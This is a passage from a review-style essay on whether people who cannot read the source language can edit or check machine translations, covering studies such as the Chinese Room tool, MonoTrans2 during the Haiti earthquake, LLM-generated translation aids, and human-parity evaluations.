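People's impressions are a poor guide to whether such suggestions work. In Koehn's experiment, students who knew both French and English rated the combination of phrase lists and completions 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and plain post-editing 2.9. Five thought they had been most accurate with the combination, and only one with post-editing. But post-editing was faster, at 2.7 seconds per word compared with 3.3 for the combination, and the judges accepted slightly more of the sentences it produced, 55% compared with 53%.

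### Taking the source sentence apart

*Correcting Automatic Translations through Collaborations between MT and Monolingual Target-Language Users* (Albrecht, Hwa and Marai, 2009) describes The Chinese Room, software that gave editors much more of the source. It is named after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but handles Chinese text by following instructions. The software showed one Chinese sentence at a time with Google's statistical translation, and lines linked the English words to the Chinese ones. Under the Chinese, it listed dictionary meanings for each word and for each character within the word. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so a program can divide a sentence in the wrong places, and the character meanings helped editors notice these errors.

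Coloured brackets marked the noun phrases, verb phrases and other parts of the Chinese sentence. Editors could select any part and ask for a new translation, with a few alternatives. They could also search for other Chinese sentences that contained the same phrase, some of which had human translations.

One of Google's translations began "Two years ago this month", which is fluent but wrong. An editor who saw only the English would have had no reason to doubt it. In The Chinese Room, the way the linking lines crossed suggested that "two" and "months" belonged together. The dictionary could also expose a missing "not", since the Chinese word would still be on the screen with its meaning beside it.

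Eight people who did not know Chinese corrected translations of four passages, which averaged 11.5 sentences. Two were news articles, one about a new electronic toy and one about the basketball player Michael Jordan's knee injury. The other two were extracts from a Chinese translation of Jack London's *Martin Eden*, and none of the eight knew the novel. Each person corrected one news article and one extract with the full software, and the other two passages with only the English output of the whole document. Two bilingual judges rated how much of the meaning each sentence conveyed, and Albrecht and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

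| Passage | Raw output | Edited without the tool | Edited with the tool | Bilingual translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic toy | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Jordan's knee | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Novel, first extract | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Novel, second extract | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| All sentences | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Editors closed about 15% of the gap between the raw output and the bilingual translator without the tool, and a little over a third with it. The tool made no difference on the toy article, where the raw output was good enough for editors to guess most of the rest.

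Editors took longer to achieve this gain, averaging 6.3 minutes per sentence with the tool and 2.5 minutes without it, partly because they gave up on fewer sentences. The study cannot separate the effect of the extra information from the effect of working longer. But the editors without the tool were also free to spend longer, and probably stopped because there was nothing more they could find out.

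On the basketball article, the four people who had the tool scored 0.46, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.73, and the highest score equalled the bilingual translator's. The two highest scorers knew more about basketball than the others. Albrecht and colleagues do not report how much the four people without the tool knew about it, so knowledge of the sport may explain part of the difference between the two groups. Still, the lowest score with the tool was above the average of 0.35 without it. The tool and subject knowledge may also be more useful together, because an editor with a few dictionary meanings still has to decide how they fit together.

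The tool also helped people more if they had never studied language technology. The three people in that group scored 0.35 without it and 0.51 with it, while the other five scored 0.47 and 0.54. The groups are tiny, but the results support the suspicion that Schwartz's editor, who worked on machine translation, succeeded partly because she knew how translation programs go wrong.

In one sentence from the novel, the raw output compared a man to a frightened horse and ended with "as a Lieju Wangbangbian almost Pengfan the piano stool". An editor without the tool tidied the first half and left the three untranslated Chinese words where they were. An editor with the tool wrote that the man startled like a horse, fell back and almost knocked over the piano stool, which is close to the bilingual translator's version. The judges scored the first edit 0.26 and the second 0.78.

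No editor could correct some of the other errors. One Chinese character can mean "beautiful" or "the United States", and a man in the novel who was responsive to beauty became one who "was sensitive to the United States". Many editors suspected an error but could not correct it, because the program and the searchable examples came mostly from news, where the character usually means the country. Names were just as hard to correct. A spokeswoman for the toy company was called Kasumi Nakanishi, but the program had apparently translated parts of her name as ordinary words, and one editor with the tool called her "West" and wrote that she would soon be vice president. This looks like the false repairs that Koehn's and Koponen's students made, although this editor had a dictionary. The judges gave the sentence 0.68, not much below the bilingual translator's 0.75, so the average scores can hide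 a serious mistake about one person.

Albrecht and colleagues also calculated the score if someone picked the best of the four edits of each sentence. It would rise to 0.70 with the tool and 0.54 without it. The 0.70 is an upper limit, because no editor would know which version is best without reading the Chinese. Still, it suggests that several monolingual people could do better together than any one of them alone.

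*Translating a Language You Don't Know In the Chinese Room* (Hermjakob, May and colleagues, 2018) describes a later tool, also called the Chinese Room, that lets people translate from languages such as Uyghur with the resources a translation program would normally use. The researchers intended it for producing small collections of translated text when bilinguals are scarce. They report that its users wrote "perfectly fluent and nearly adequate translations", with meaning again weaker than fluency.

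### Asking someone who speaks the other language

Unlike a dictionary, a person who speaks the source language can explain what the writer meant, even without knowing English. Resnik, Buzek and colleagues (2010) built a procedure on this idea in *Improving Translation via Targeted Paraphrasing*. Readers of the target text mark the parts that look wrong. Software traces each marked part back to the source words that produced it, and source speakers paraphrase those words. The program then translates the reworded sentences, and the best-scoring result becomes the new translation.

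One example is an English sentence about two candidates "locked in a virtual tie" for a seat in the US Senate. In the French output, "tie" became *cravate*, a necktie, and "Massachusetts' Attorney General" kept its English word order. An English speaker could reword the second phrase as "the Attorney General of Massachusetts", which the program translated correctly, but the necktie error remained. The procedure repairs an error only when someone finds a wording that the program translates correctly.

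In a pilot, Resnik and colleagues paid workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk to process 11 sentences from the Chinese Wikipedia article on water. Adequacy ratings rose from 2.91 to 3.49 out of 5, and fluency ratings from 2.36 to 3.32. Always picking the most fluent of the new versions would have raised adequacy to 3.73. On 49 sentences from a NIST test set, BLEU rose from 28.3 to 30.0, at about 11 cents per sentence. Giving the program an equal number of extra attempts at the original wording hardly changed the score, even when the researchers used the reference translations to choose the best attempt, so the new wordings contributed something that the extra attempts did not.

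This procedure does not correct content errors that read fluently, because source speakers see only the phrases that someone has marked. Resnik and colleagues ruled it out for medical reports, contracts and literary works, which they thought a bilingual translator must check.

Hu, Bederson and Resnik (2010), in *Translation by iterative collaboration between monolingual users*, had described a fuller exchange between the two sides, and the same group developed it into a system called MonoTrans2. It works as follows when the source is Haitian Creole and the target is English:

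1. A program translates the Creole sentence into English.
2. English speakers mark phrases that look wrong, write better versions, and vote for or against the existing ones.
3. The program translates the new English versions back into Creole, and traces the marked phrases to the Creole words behind them.
4. Creole speakers vote on the versions they can now read. They can also reword the sentence, or explain a marked phrase with another wording, a picture or a link to a web page.
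5. The program translates the rewordings into English and attaches the explanations to the matching English phrases, and the English speakers try again.

Participants can work without waiting for one another, and the version with the most support at any time is the current translation. A picture can convey meaning without going through the translation program. The Creole speakers' votes matter just as much, because these people know what the original says. If an English version left out a "not", English speakers might not notice, but a Creole speaker who read that version translated back into Creole could vote it down, unless the program had accidentally restored the "not".

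Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) first tested MonoTrans2 on children's books, with German and Spanish speakers. Two bilingual judges both gave full marks for fluency and adequacy to 68% of the MonoTrans2 sentences, compared with 10% of Google's. This is one of the best results for people who cannot read the source, but children's books use simple language, and each sentence helps explain the next.

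The emergency messages from Haiti were harder. After the January 2010 earthquake, people could text a free number to report that they were trapped or hurt. Bilingual volunteers, many of them Haitians living abroad, translated some messages within ten minutes. One translation read "Undergoing children delivery Delmas 31". The English is poor, but rescuers could tell from it that a woman was in labour and where she was. *The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario* (Hu, Resnik and colleagues, 2011) used messages of this kind to study what could be done if there were too few bilingual volunteers.

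Hu and colleagues recruited 26 English speakers in the United States and four Creole speakers in Haiti who knew no English. Over 13 days, the English speakers worked 29 hours and the Creole speakers 15. The participants finished only 207 of the 1,347 messages loaded into the system. A message counted as finished if it had at least three candidate translations and at least three votes for the winner. Because the organisers of the contest that supplied the messages had meanwhile reshuffled the test data, only 136 finished messages were left for evaluation. Two English speakers compared each translation with a reference, and it counted as correct only if both gave it full marks for adequacy, regardless of style.

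| Set of messages | Google's output correct | MonoTrans2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 76 messages from the development set | 18 (24%) | 30 (39%) |
| 60 messages from the test set | 15 (25%) | 23 (38%) |

The two sets agree closely, which makes the gain more believable than either set would alone. Even so, more than 60% of the messages the participants finished did not convey the full meaning. Hu and colleagues suggest this was because the messages used abbreviations and broken grammar, the messages were seldom related to one another, and Google's Creole system was still at an early stage.

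The test had no group of English speakers working alone, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the Creole side. In a separate analysis of 330 messages, those for which Creole speakers had answered more of the English speakers' queries improved more in adequacy, but not in fluency. This is consistent with the answers supplying meaning and the English speakers supplying style. In the dissertation *Crowdsourced Monolingual Translation*, Hu reports that the MonoTrans systems, tested in various settings, improved on both monolingual post-editing and raw output.

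The work was slow, at about 300 words a day, compared with 800 in the children's book experiment and 2,000 for a typical professional. Hu and colleagues attribute some of this to having only four Creole speakers, who worked from badly translated instructions in an internet café with an unreliable connection. They expect far more volunteers in a real disaster, and point out that most of those who helped in 2010 were not in Haiti. But those volunteers could help because they were bilingual. People who speak only Creole are much more likely to be in Haiti, where the earthquake struck, so MonoTrans2 may replace a shortage of bilinguals with a shortage of source-language speakers who are online and have time.

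### Highlights, explanations and questions

Language models can now comment on a translation at almost no cost, which removes the need to find a speaker of the other language. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) is the best test of whether such comments help monolingual people. In the study, English speakers who knew little or no Spanish saw English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. For each of 20 sentences, they decided whether the Spanish was safe to share with a neighbour or needed checking by a bilingual. Unlike monolingual post-editors, they understood the source but could not read the translation, and they edited nothing.

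The participants first decided without help, and then again with one of four aids, which Ki and colleagues assigned at random. One was a translation of the Spanish back into English. The others were:

- **Error highlights.** A model trained to find translation errors coloured the suspicious Spanish words by how serious the error seemed.
- **An explanation.** Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, assessed the translation in one or two English sentences.
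- **A question-and-answer table.** Llama 3 wrote questions about the English sentence and answered each one twice, from the English and from the Spanish after a program had put it back into English. Matching answers appeared in orange and differing ones in blue.

In the example of the tablets, one question in the table might be whether the doctor had prescribed them, with the answer "no" from the original and "yes" from the translation. The reader would then know what was wrong, whereas the highlights show only where an error may be. But the table cannot expose an error that none of its questions covers, and it had fewer than three questions per sentence on average.

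The next table shows how often participants judged correctly before and after they saw the aid. The percentages come from Ki and colleagues' counts of how decisions changed, and differ by up to two percentage points from the percentages they report. Each group had 18 people.

| Aid | Bad translations recognised | Good translations recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 47% → 54% | 73% → 75% |
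| Explanation | 53% → 68% | 73% → 69% |
| Question-and-answer table | 54% → 69% | 78% → 85% |

The participants caught more errors of meaning, at least with the explanations and the tables. With the explanations, they also became slightly more suspicious of good translations, changing 69 wrong decisions to right ones and 48 right decisions to wrong ones. With the tables, they changed 68 wrong decisions to right ones and only 28 right decisions to wrong ones. Even with the best aid, they approved about three in ten of the bad translations.

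The participants did not notice this difference between the aids. They rated the explanations and the tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, and said they were almost equally likely to use them again. Ki and colleagues asked the participants how confident they were but combined the answers with accuracy in a single score, so it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether any aid made people overconfident. People rated the explanations highly even though some switched from a right decision to a wrong one after reading them, which suggests that a confident verdict in plain English persuaded them.

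Ki and colleagues made the bad translations by inserting errors into human translations, and kept only sentences on which bilinguals largely agreed. Real errors would probably be harder to classify. The highlights, however, may help monolingual editors more than they helped the study's participants. One participant complained that the highlights were useless without the meaning of the highlighted words. An editor who reads the target language would understand those words and could at least look for another reading that fits the context.

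Ki and colleagues leave testing with readers of the target language to future work, and no one seems to have published such a test since. The explanations would be easy to adapt, since the model could write them in the editor's language. The tables would need more work, because the answers from the source would also have to be machine-translated before the editor could read them.

The explanations are only as good as the model's comparison of the source with the translation. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models judged translations. In a 2024 experiment, giving the models a reference translation generally improved their agreement with human judges more than giving them the source did. A 2025 experiment found that models often failed to pick the better of two translations when only the source could show which was better. Newer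 models may have improved, but an editor would most need explanations for errors that only the source reveals, since a reader can often find other errors from the target text alone.

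## When fluent text no longer signals an accurate translation

Monolingual editing depends on the assumption that a mistranslation usually leaves a flaw the reader can see. That assumption was fairly safe for the rule-based and statistical systems in the Finnish experiment, where nearly every sentence with the wrong meaning was also bad Finnish. It is much less safe for neural systems and language models.

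The difference between statistical and neural systems matters most when a text is unlike their training data. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, tested both on unfamiliar subject matter. The statistical output was mostly adequate (faithful to the source's meaning) but not fluent, while the neural output was mostly fluent but not adequate. A monolingual editor can improve a clumsy sentence that keeps the meaning, but has no reason to change a fluent one that gets it wrong.

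### What readers of neural output noticed

Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, measured how many errors of meaning readers miss when they have only the translation. At the end of January 2020, she translated 222 English film and product reviews, about 1,500 sentences, into Croatian and Serbian with the online translators of Google, Bing and Amazon, all neural by then. Her readers were researchers and students in computational linguistics who were native speakers of Croatian or Serbian and fluent in English.

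The readers first saw only the translations. They marked words they could not understand as major problems, and words they understood but found ungrammatical or badly phrased as minor ones. About two weeks later they compared the same translations with the English and marked words that changed the meaning, and words that kept the meaning but were poorly chosen. The table shows word counts for the two rounds combined. The bottom right figure is the number of words in the text minus the other figures.

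| Verdict without the English | Meaning wrong | Meaning kept, wording poor | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not understand | 885 | 342 | 660 |
| Understood, but found faulty | 490 | 1,254 | 929 |
| No complaint | 588 | 943 | about 13,700 |

Readers had no complaint about 588 (30%) of the 1,963 words with the wrong meaning. They found another 25% faulty but understandable, which Popović counts as potentially misleading because a reader may well accept them. Only the remaining 45% were incomprehensible enough to alert a reader.

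Fluency was still some guide to accuracy. The meaning was wrong in 47% of the words that readers could not understand, 18% of those that only sounded faulty, and 4% of those that drew no complaint. But readers also failed to understand 660 words that were correctly translated, a third of them because of errors in the surrounding words. In one review, a missing "which" and a few other faults led readers to mark several correct words as incomprehensible. An editor who rewrote everything incomprehensible would therefore have changed many correct translations.

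Omissions were the hardest errors to see. Of all the gaps that readers marked in either round, they marked 71.5% only when they had the English, 9.3% in both rounds, and 19.2% only in the first round, when nothing was missing. Without the English, readers overlooked nearly nine in ten of the real omissions, and about two-thirds of the gaps they suspected did not exist.

Many of the hidden errors came from words with two meanings. "The mummy's ghost", in a film review, became "the mother's ghost", and "extremely uncomfortable" became "extremely awkward". Ambiguous words accounted for 24% of the errors that readers did not complain about and 27% of those they found incomprehensible. The type of error was therefore as poor a guide to whether readers would notice it as to whether the Finnish students could repair it.

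These figures come from people who knew English, which probably helped them notice mistranslations. Popović suggests repeating the test with readers who don't know the source language. Her instructions may also have led readers to miss some mistranslations, because she asked them to mark what they could not understand. Someone looking for mistranslations might have questioned the mention of a mother's ghost in a film about a mummy.

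The readers were also not very consistent with one another. Popović calls their agreement high because they gave the same label to more than 70% of the words. If that figure covers every word in the text, they would have agreed on about 62% by chance, because most words had no errors.

### Sentences unrelated to the source

The most alarming errors of neural systems are fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019) counted them automatically in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*. They built statistical and neural systems to translate six languages into English, trained both on the same data, and tested them on 1,982 segments of TED talks. A program labelled a translation "fluently inadequate" if its word order looked like normal English but its words had little in common with the reference translation.

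One neural system translated a Chinese sentence about crows teaching skills to their young as "I'm afraid I'm not going to have to go to bed". A statistical system trained on the same data produced "parents also teach their children the skills like this", which is awkward and omits the crows, but an editor could work with it.

The neural systems consistently produced more fluent but inaccurate translations than the statistical ones, though even in the worst system these made up less than 2% of segments. The rate fell when Martindale and colleagues gave the systems extra training on TED talks. An editor working on a specialised text is therefore more likely to encounter such errors with a general-purpose program than with one trained on similar texts.

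The 2% covers only extreme failures. Martindale and colleagues counted a translation as inadequate only if it was about as far from the reference as a randomly paired sentence would be. A translation that dropped the "not" from the sentence about the tablets would share nearly all its words with the reference and pass as adequate. The fluency test was also crude. Human judges had rated 57% of a set of older translations as fluent, and they agreed with only 61% of the test's "fluent" labels on that set. Martindale and colleagues therefore think they overestimated the number of complete failures, but their method could not have counted the small, plausible errors that Popović's readers missed.

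### The case for reading without the source

*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* provides the strongest evidence against this pessimistic view. It found that a reader could detect 98% of errors from the Portuguese alone, whereas Popović's readers missed 30% of the wrong words. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 98% counts errors a reader could detect in principle, while Popović recorded what her readers noticed.

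The 98% may also give conspicuous errors too much weight. The researchers counted 149 major errors, which is the sum of the major errors that the four translators marked when they had the English. An error that all four noticed therefore seems to count four times, while a subtle one that only one translator spotted counts once.

On average, the translators marked a similar number of errors with and without the source. For Microsoft's output in the comparison with DeepL, they averaged 43 errors either way. Individual translators varied widely, though. One marked 29 errors without the English and 13 with it, while another marked 28 without it and 36 with it, so the equal averages do not show that the translators found the same errors.

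The undetectable errors were small and believable. In a travel review, "the mountain ridge was steep" became "the mountain ridge was incredible", which an enthusiastic tourist might write. In another passage, a restaurant's "pan cake" became "cake".

The translators were also only slightly less confident without the source, rating their confidence at 8 out of 10, compared with 9 or a little more with it. They thought reading without the source took less time (3.75 out of 10, compared with 6.5) but slightly more effort.

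### What readers do with a wrong translation

People without the source seem to judge a translation largely by how it reads. Popović summarises a 2018 survey by Martindale and Carpuat in which users strongly disliked clumsy translations but minded errors of meaning much less. In the 2025 museum experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested the practical effects of this by having visitors match pictures to translated Spanish messages. Each visitor saw four translations, of which the first and last were correct and the middle two contained errors. Depending on the group, the errors were clumsy but harmless English, a harmless change of meaning, or a change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

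In the statistical model, misleading translations cut the odds of choosing the right picture to roughly a ninth of the odds with a correct translation. Visitors who knew Spanish well were not affected. The 353 who knew some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the changes of meaning, and the misleading translations fooled them too. Knowing a little of the source language therefore gave little protection, which is relevant to editors who have the source but only half understand it.

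Visitors' confidence in their choices did not differ significantly with the type of error. But visitors misled by the translation more often said they had tried comparing the English with the Spanish, because the software told them after each choice whether it was right. They didn't know enough Spanish for the comparison to help.

Visitors who saw clumsy but harmless English were at least as reluctant to use the translator again as those who were misled. They rated their willingness at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.90 for visitors who saw errors that pointed to the wrong picture and 3.00 for those who saw harmless changes of meaning. Xiao and colleagues report some of these differences as significant, but they are tiny, and real users often never learn that a translation was wrong.

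The result for visitors with no Spanish is less certain than it looks. There were only 63 of them, about 21 for each type of error, so the small sample may partly explain why their ratings of good and bad translations did not differ significantly. The setting was also a game with nothing at stake. Xiao and colleagues warn against generalising too far, and suspect that people who volunteer for a study in a museum look at translations more carefully than most users do, in which case ordinary users would do worse.

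### Whether editing still does more good than harm

No published experiment since 2017 seems to have had people edit neural or language-model output without the source, though a short search could have missed one. The students in Geneva came close in 2020, when they began editing DeepL's output before opening the English source, but they could look at the source whenever they wanted.

Opinions about whether editors need the source text are easier to find than tests. In *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell had postgraduate translation students in Milan edit DeepL's Italian versions of two short Wikipedia extracts, one about Slovakia and one about the Euromaidan protests in Ukraine. They rated the usefulness of having the English source at 8 out of 10, and Farrell infers that editing these texts without it would have been unwise. He is probably right, but nobody in the study edited without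 it, and Koehn's students had shown that people can badly misjudge which aids make them more accurate.

Without an experiment, the effect of editing better output can only be estimated from the rates in the Finnish study. If editors repair a share *r* of the wrong sentences and damage a share *d* of the right ones, editing helps when *w* × *r* > (1 − *w*) × *d*, or equivalently when *w* > *d* / (*r* + *d*), where *w* is the share of the edited sentences that were wrong to begin with. The Finnish students repaired 40% and damaged 22%, so at those rates editing helps only if more than about 36% (0.22 / 0.62) of the sentences were wrong.

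The next table applies the Finnish rates to 100 hypothetical edited sentences, with a different number of wrong ones in each of three rows. The first row roughly matches the mix in the Finnish experiment, and the last is an invented case with much better output.

| Wrong before editing | Repaired | Damaged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 30 | 6 | 26 | 50 |
| 36 | 14 | 14 | 64 | 64 |
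| 10 | 4 | 20 | 90 | 74 |

In the last row, the same editors who nearly doubled the count of correct sentences in 2015 reduce the number of correct sentences from 90 to 74. They edit as well as before, but they have fewer errors to repair and more correct sentences to spoil.

The calculation covers only the sentences an editor changes, so the result depends heavily on which ones the editor chooses. Popović's counts allow a rough check. If her readers had rewritten only what they could not understand, 47% of the words they changed would already have had the wrong meaning, which is above the break-even point. If they had rewritten everything that sounded faulty, the share would have been 30%, which is below it. The comparison is loose because she counted words and the Finnish study counted sentences. Minor corrections also probably do less damage than the 22% implies, because correcting a wrong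 ending seldom changes the meaning. But an editor who changes only passages that make no sense seems to have better odds than one who polishes everything.

The repair rate has probably changed too, but it is not obvious in which direction. In better output, the sentences around an error are more likely to be right, which helps an editor work out the correct meaning. This would raise the repair rate, as with the Finnish sentence about Latin names. But the errors that remain look right. An editor who changes a sentence for its style without suspecting its content will leave the wrong meaning in place, which lowers the rate.

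Results from students who edited GPT-5.0 translations in 2025 suggest that the second effect can be large. Scourneau and De Faria Pires found that the students corrected 30.6% of the errors in the plainer French version and 15.2% of those in the more idiomatic one. Because the students had the English source and some of the errors were matters of style, these figures don't directly measure how often an editor without the source would recover a lost meaning.

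The damage rate has probably fallen, because editors who trust the output leave more of it alone. The GPT-5.0 experiment supports this, but only weakly, since it had six students per version. The two annotators' totals imply that students introduced about five to seven new errors per text in the plainer version and one to three in the idiomatic one, assuming each marked error received exactly one label.

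Only the ratio between the two rates affects the break-even point. If editors now repaired half as many wrong sentences as in 2015 and also damaged half as many right ones, the break-even point would still be about 36%. If they repaired 20% and damaged 5%, it would fall to 20%, and if they repaired 15% but still damaged 22%, it would rise to 59%. Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. But the share of wrong sentences has almost certainly dropped, at least for widely used languages and ordinary subjects, which makes editing more likely to damage more sentences than it repairs.

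As machine-translated text improves, editors become more tempted to damage a correct sentence by clarifying something the source left vague. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* points out that an accurate translation has to preserve what the source leaves open as well as what it states. Its example is a sentence that doesn't settle which proposal was rejected. An editor who specified that it was, say, the minister's proposal would improve the prose but add a claim that the writer never made. The editor would need the source to know that the vagueness came from the writer.

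Editing also improves readability, which counting correct meanings does not measure. In 2010 and 2014, monolingual editors turned barely readable output into decent English, which was useful even where they could not get every fact right. Neural output mostly reads well already, so editors have less room to improve its readability.

### Current practice and rules

According to Farrell, ISO 18587 (2017), the international standard for post-editing services, defines post-editing as work with the source, the raw output and the final translation. Editing without the source therefore doesn't count as post-editing under the standard. The standard also recommends keeping as much of the raw output as possible. Farrell objects that this makes texts repetitive, but it would be sensible advice for an editor without the source, because it reduces the risk of damaging correct sentences.

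Neural output saves bilinguals time, which also weakens the old economic argument for doing without them. Farrell's students took about 38 minutes to translate the Slovakia extract and 23 to edit DeepL's version. For the Ukraine extract, they took about 39 and 20 minutes. When a bilingual can edit good raw output in a little over half the time translation takes, a monolingual editor saves less by taking over part of the work.

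Most people who use machine translation are not covered by any such standard. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that Google's translation app had been installed more than a billion times by 2021, and that 99.97% of machine translation users are not professionals. They also cite a 2024 report that public service workers in Britain frequently use machine translation at work without formal training. Such users rarely edit the text, but like monolingual editors, they have to decide whether to believe it.

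Some researchers want to evaluate machine translation without the source text more often. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* argues that evaluators who need only one language are easier to find, especially for less common language pairs, and may be cheaper. A year later, *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* argued against this approach, saying that no one can judge adequacy from the translation alone.

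The eBay results support the cheaper method, rating translations without the source, for a company choosing between two programs. The translators gave DeepL an average of 4.7 out of 5 without the source and 4.6 with it, and gave Microsoft 3.8 both times, so the choice would have been the same. The results don't support this method for checking whether a particular help page is correct. One translated eBay page told readers they could usually buy items under $5,000 without an account. The program had dropped the next sentence, which said they needed an account to bid in an auction, and nothing in the Portuguese showed that it was missing.

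## Whether a translation can be checked by someone who could not have made it

The missing sentence on the eBay page makes it tempting to conclude that nobody can check a translation they could not have made. The argument for something like this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Checking a translation means finding out whether it has the same meaning as the source, which requires comparing the two.
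2. A monolingual editor cannot make this comparison.
3. The editor can only test whether the target text is grammatical, coherent and plausible.
4. Some mistranslations pass all these tests, so passing them does not show that a translation is right.
5. Whoever does make the comparison must understand the source, as a translator must. Checking therefore takes some of the knowledge that translating takes.

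The argument that a checker needs some knowledge of the source language does not show that the checker must know enough to translate. A second-year student of German would translate a hospital note badly, but with the German sentence about the tablets in view, the student could see that the English left out *nicht* ("not").

### How well the premises hold

There is good evidence that mistranslations can look right. In Popović's study, readers did not object to three in ten of the mistranslated words. Editors who know the subject will miss fewer errors, but they still can't spot a wrong figure if the correct one was first published in the source.

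The editor's tests can also fail a correct translation. If the original is muddled, a faithful translation will be muddled too, and an editor who mistakes the muddle for a translation error will make the translation less accurate by tidying it up. Balk and colleagues suspected that their researchers had this difficulty with the trial reports. A monolingual editor therefore can't be certain that a translation is wrong either, although some errors are nearly certain, such as a necktie in a Senate race.

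Editors also have some tests that the argument leaves out. They can look for another account of the same events, as three of Nitzke's participants did, or act on the translation and see what happens. For example, someone who follows translated instructions for removing a virus will soon learn whether they work. But these methods test whether the text is true or useful, not whether it is faithful to the source. If a journalist got the facts wrong, a faithful translation will contradict the other reports, and an editor who changes it to match them makes the translation worse.

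A monolingual editor can sometimes compare the two texts with help. The Chinese Room gave its users dictionary meanings for the words in a Chinese sentence, and MonoTrans2 let Creole speakers compare a message with a version translated back into Creole. In a study by Ki and colleagues, English speakers relied on the right Spanish sentences significantly more often when they were given back-translations than when they were given error highlights. In each case, a program or another person supplied the knowledge of the other language, and the check could be no better than that knowledge.

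### What the person lacks

People may be unable to check a translation because researchers have withheld the source text, because they cannot read it, or because they can read both texts well but do not know how to translate.

In studies that withheld the source text, the editors could often have translated it themselves. Nitzke's participants made far fewer content errors when they translated from scratch than when they edited without the English source. These results show that skill in translating helps little without a source to compare the text with. They don't show whether someone who could not have made a translation could check it with the source.

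Koehn's students and most of the editors in the Russian study could not read the source, so they could neither translate it nor compare it with the English. Their failures are consistent with the argument, but also with the claim that a checker must be a competent translator.

To find out whether checking a translation takes less skill than producing one, researchers would have to study people who can read both texts but could not have written a good translation. Some of the forum users in the Norton experiments may have been like this, but their English was uneven. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the 36 visitors with high Spanish proficiency noticed every type of error, unlike those who knew only some Spanish. But the 36 could probably have translated such short messages themselves, so that experiment doesn't settle the question either.

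### Readers of both languages who do not translate

The most relevant evidence comes from a dispute over a 2018 claim by Microsoft researchers that their neural system translated Chinese news into English as well as humans did. Their evaluators were bilingual crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) repeated the evaluation with two professional translators and three bilingual language technology researchers, who were native Chinese speakers with advanced English and no translation qualifications.

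For each Chinese sentence, the evaluators ranked a human translation and the machine translations from Microsoft and Google. They could also see the Chinese sentences before and after it. The table gives the scores Toral and colleagues calculated from these rankings, using only articles first written in Chinese. Higher scores are better.

| Translation | Professional translators | Other bilinguals |
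|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google | −3.46 | −2.27 |

The professionals and the other bilinguals ranked the translations in the same order, with Google's far behind. The professionals clearly preferred the human translation to Microsoft's, while the other bilinguals' preference was small and not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, at 0.25 compared with 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

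The bilinguals were judging English, their second language, whereas one of the professionals was a native speaker, which could explain part of the difference. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, avoided this problem by choosing non-translators who were native speakers of the target language and had reached at least C1, the second-highest level on the European scale, in the source language. These non-translators and a group of translators compared a human translation of news articles with the output of Facebook's neural system, the best in the 2019 contest. The table shows how often each group preferred each version. The remaining judgments were ties.

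| Direction and evaluators | Human better | Machine better |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2 translators | 37% | 35% |
| English to German, 3 non-translators | 37% | 42% |
| English to Russian, 4 translators | 42% | 34% |
| English to Russian, 2 non-translators | 46% | 36% |
| German to English, first translator | 46% | 34% |
| German to English, second translator | 57% | 35% |
| German to English, 1 non-translator | 19% | 66% |

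In Russian, the non-translators agreed with the translators. In German, neither group had a significant preference, although all three non-translators leaned towards the machine translation. The only German-to-English non-translator, whose taste may have been unusual, strongly preferred the machine translation, while both translators preferred the human one.

People who read both languages well seem able to tell a poor translation from a good one, but less reliable at comparing two good ones. This suggests that checking a translation takes less skill than producing one, at least for crude errors.

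Neither study asked the non-translators to translate anything, so their inability to do so is an assumption. A native speaker of German with advanced English may translate news competently. Rankings also mix accuracy with style, so a reader who prefers the machine's wording may not have overlooked a mistake. The translators are an imperfect standard too, since their agreement with one another in the 2020 study was only 0.24 to 0.33.

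Crowd workers seem to be more lenient than non-translators with advanced language skills. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) summarises a 2017 study by Castilho and colleagues, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and edited them very little. Castilho and colleagues thought that people without translation skills miss subtle differences and tend to accept sentences that are hard to improve. If so, the ability to produce a translation matters for checking one, because people who can't think of a better version have less reason to reject the one they are given. But crowd workers who want to finish quickly would also give high scores and make few edits.

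The method of checking may matter as much as who does it. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators marked and classified the errors in Chinese-to-English and English-to-German translations from a 2020 contest. Crowd workers' ratings of the same kind of output correlated poorly with this marking and ranked the programs quite differently. But professional translators who used simpler rating methods also missed the large gap between human and machine translations that the detailed marking revealed. Their ability to translate did not make up for a superficial comparison, as with the students in Geneva who spent four seconds on each English sentence.

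### Judges with a trusted translation

Koehn's judges, like the students, could not have translated the Arabic and Chinese news stories. They could still give useful verdicts on hundreds of sentences because Koehn, who had no bilingual judges, gave them a reference translation from a professional agency.

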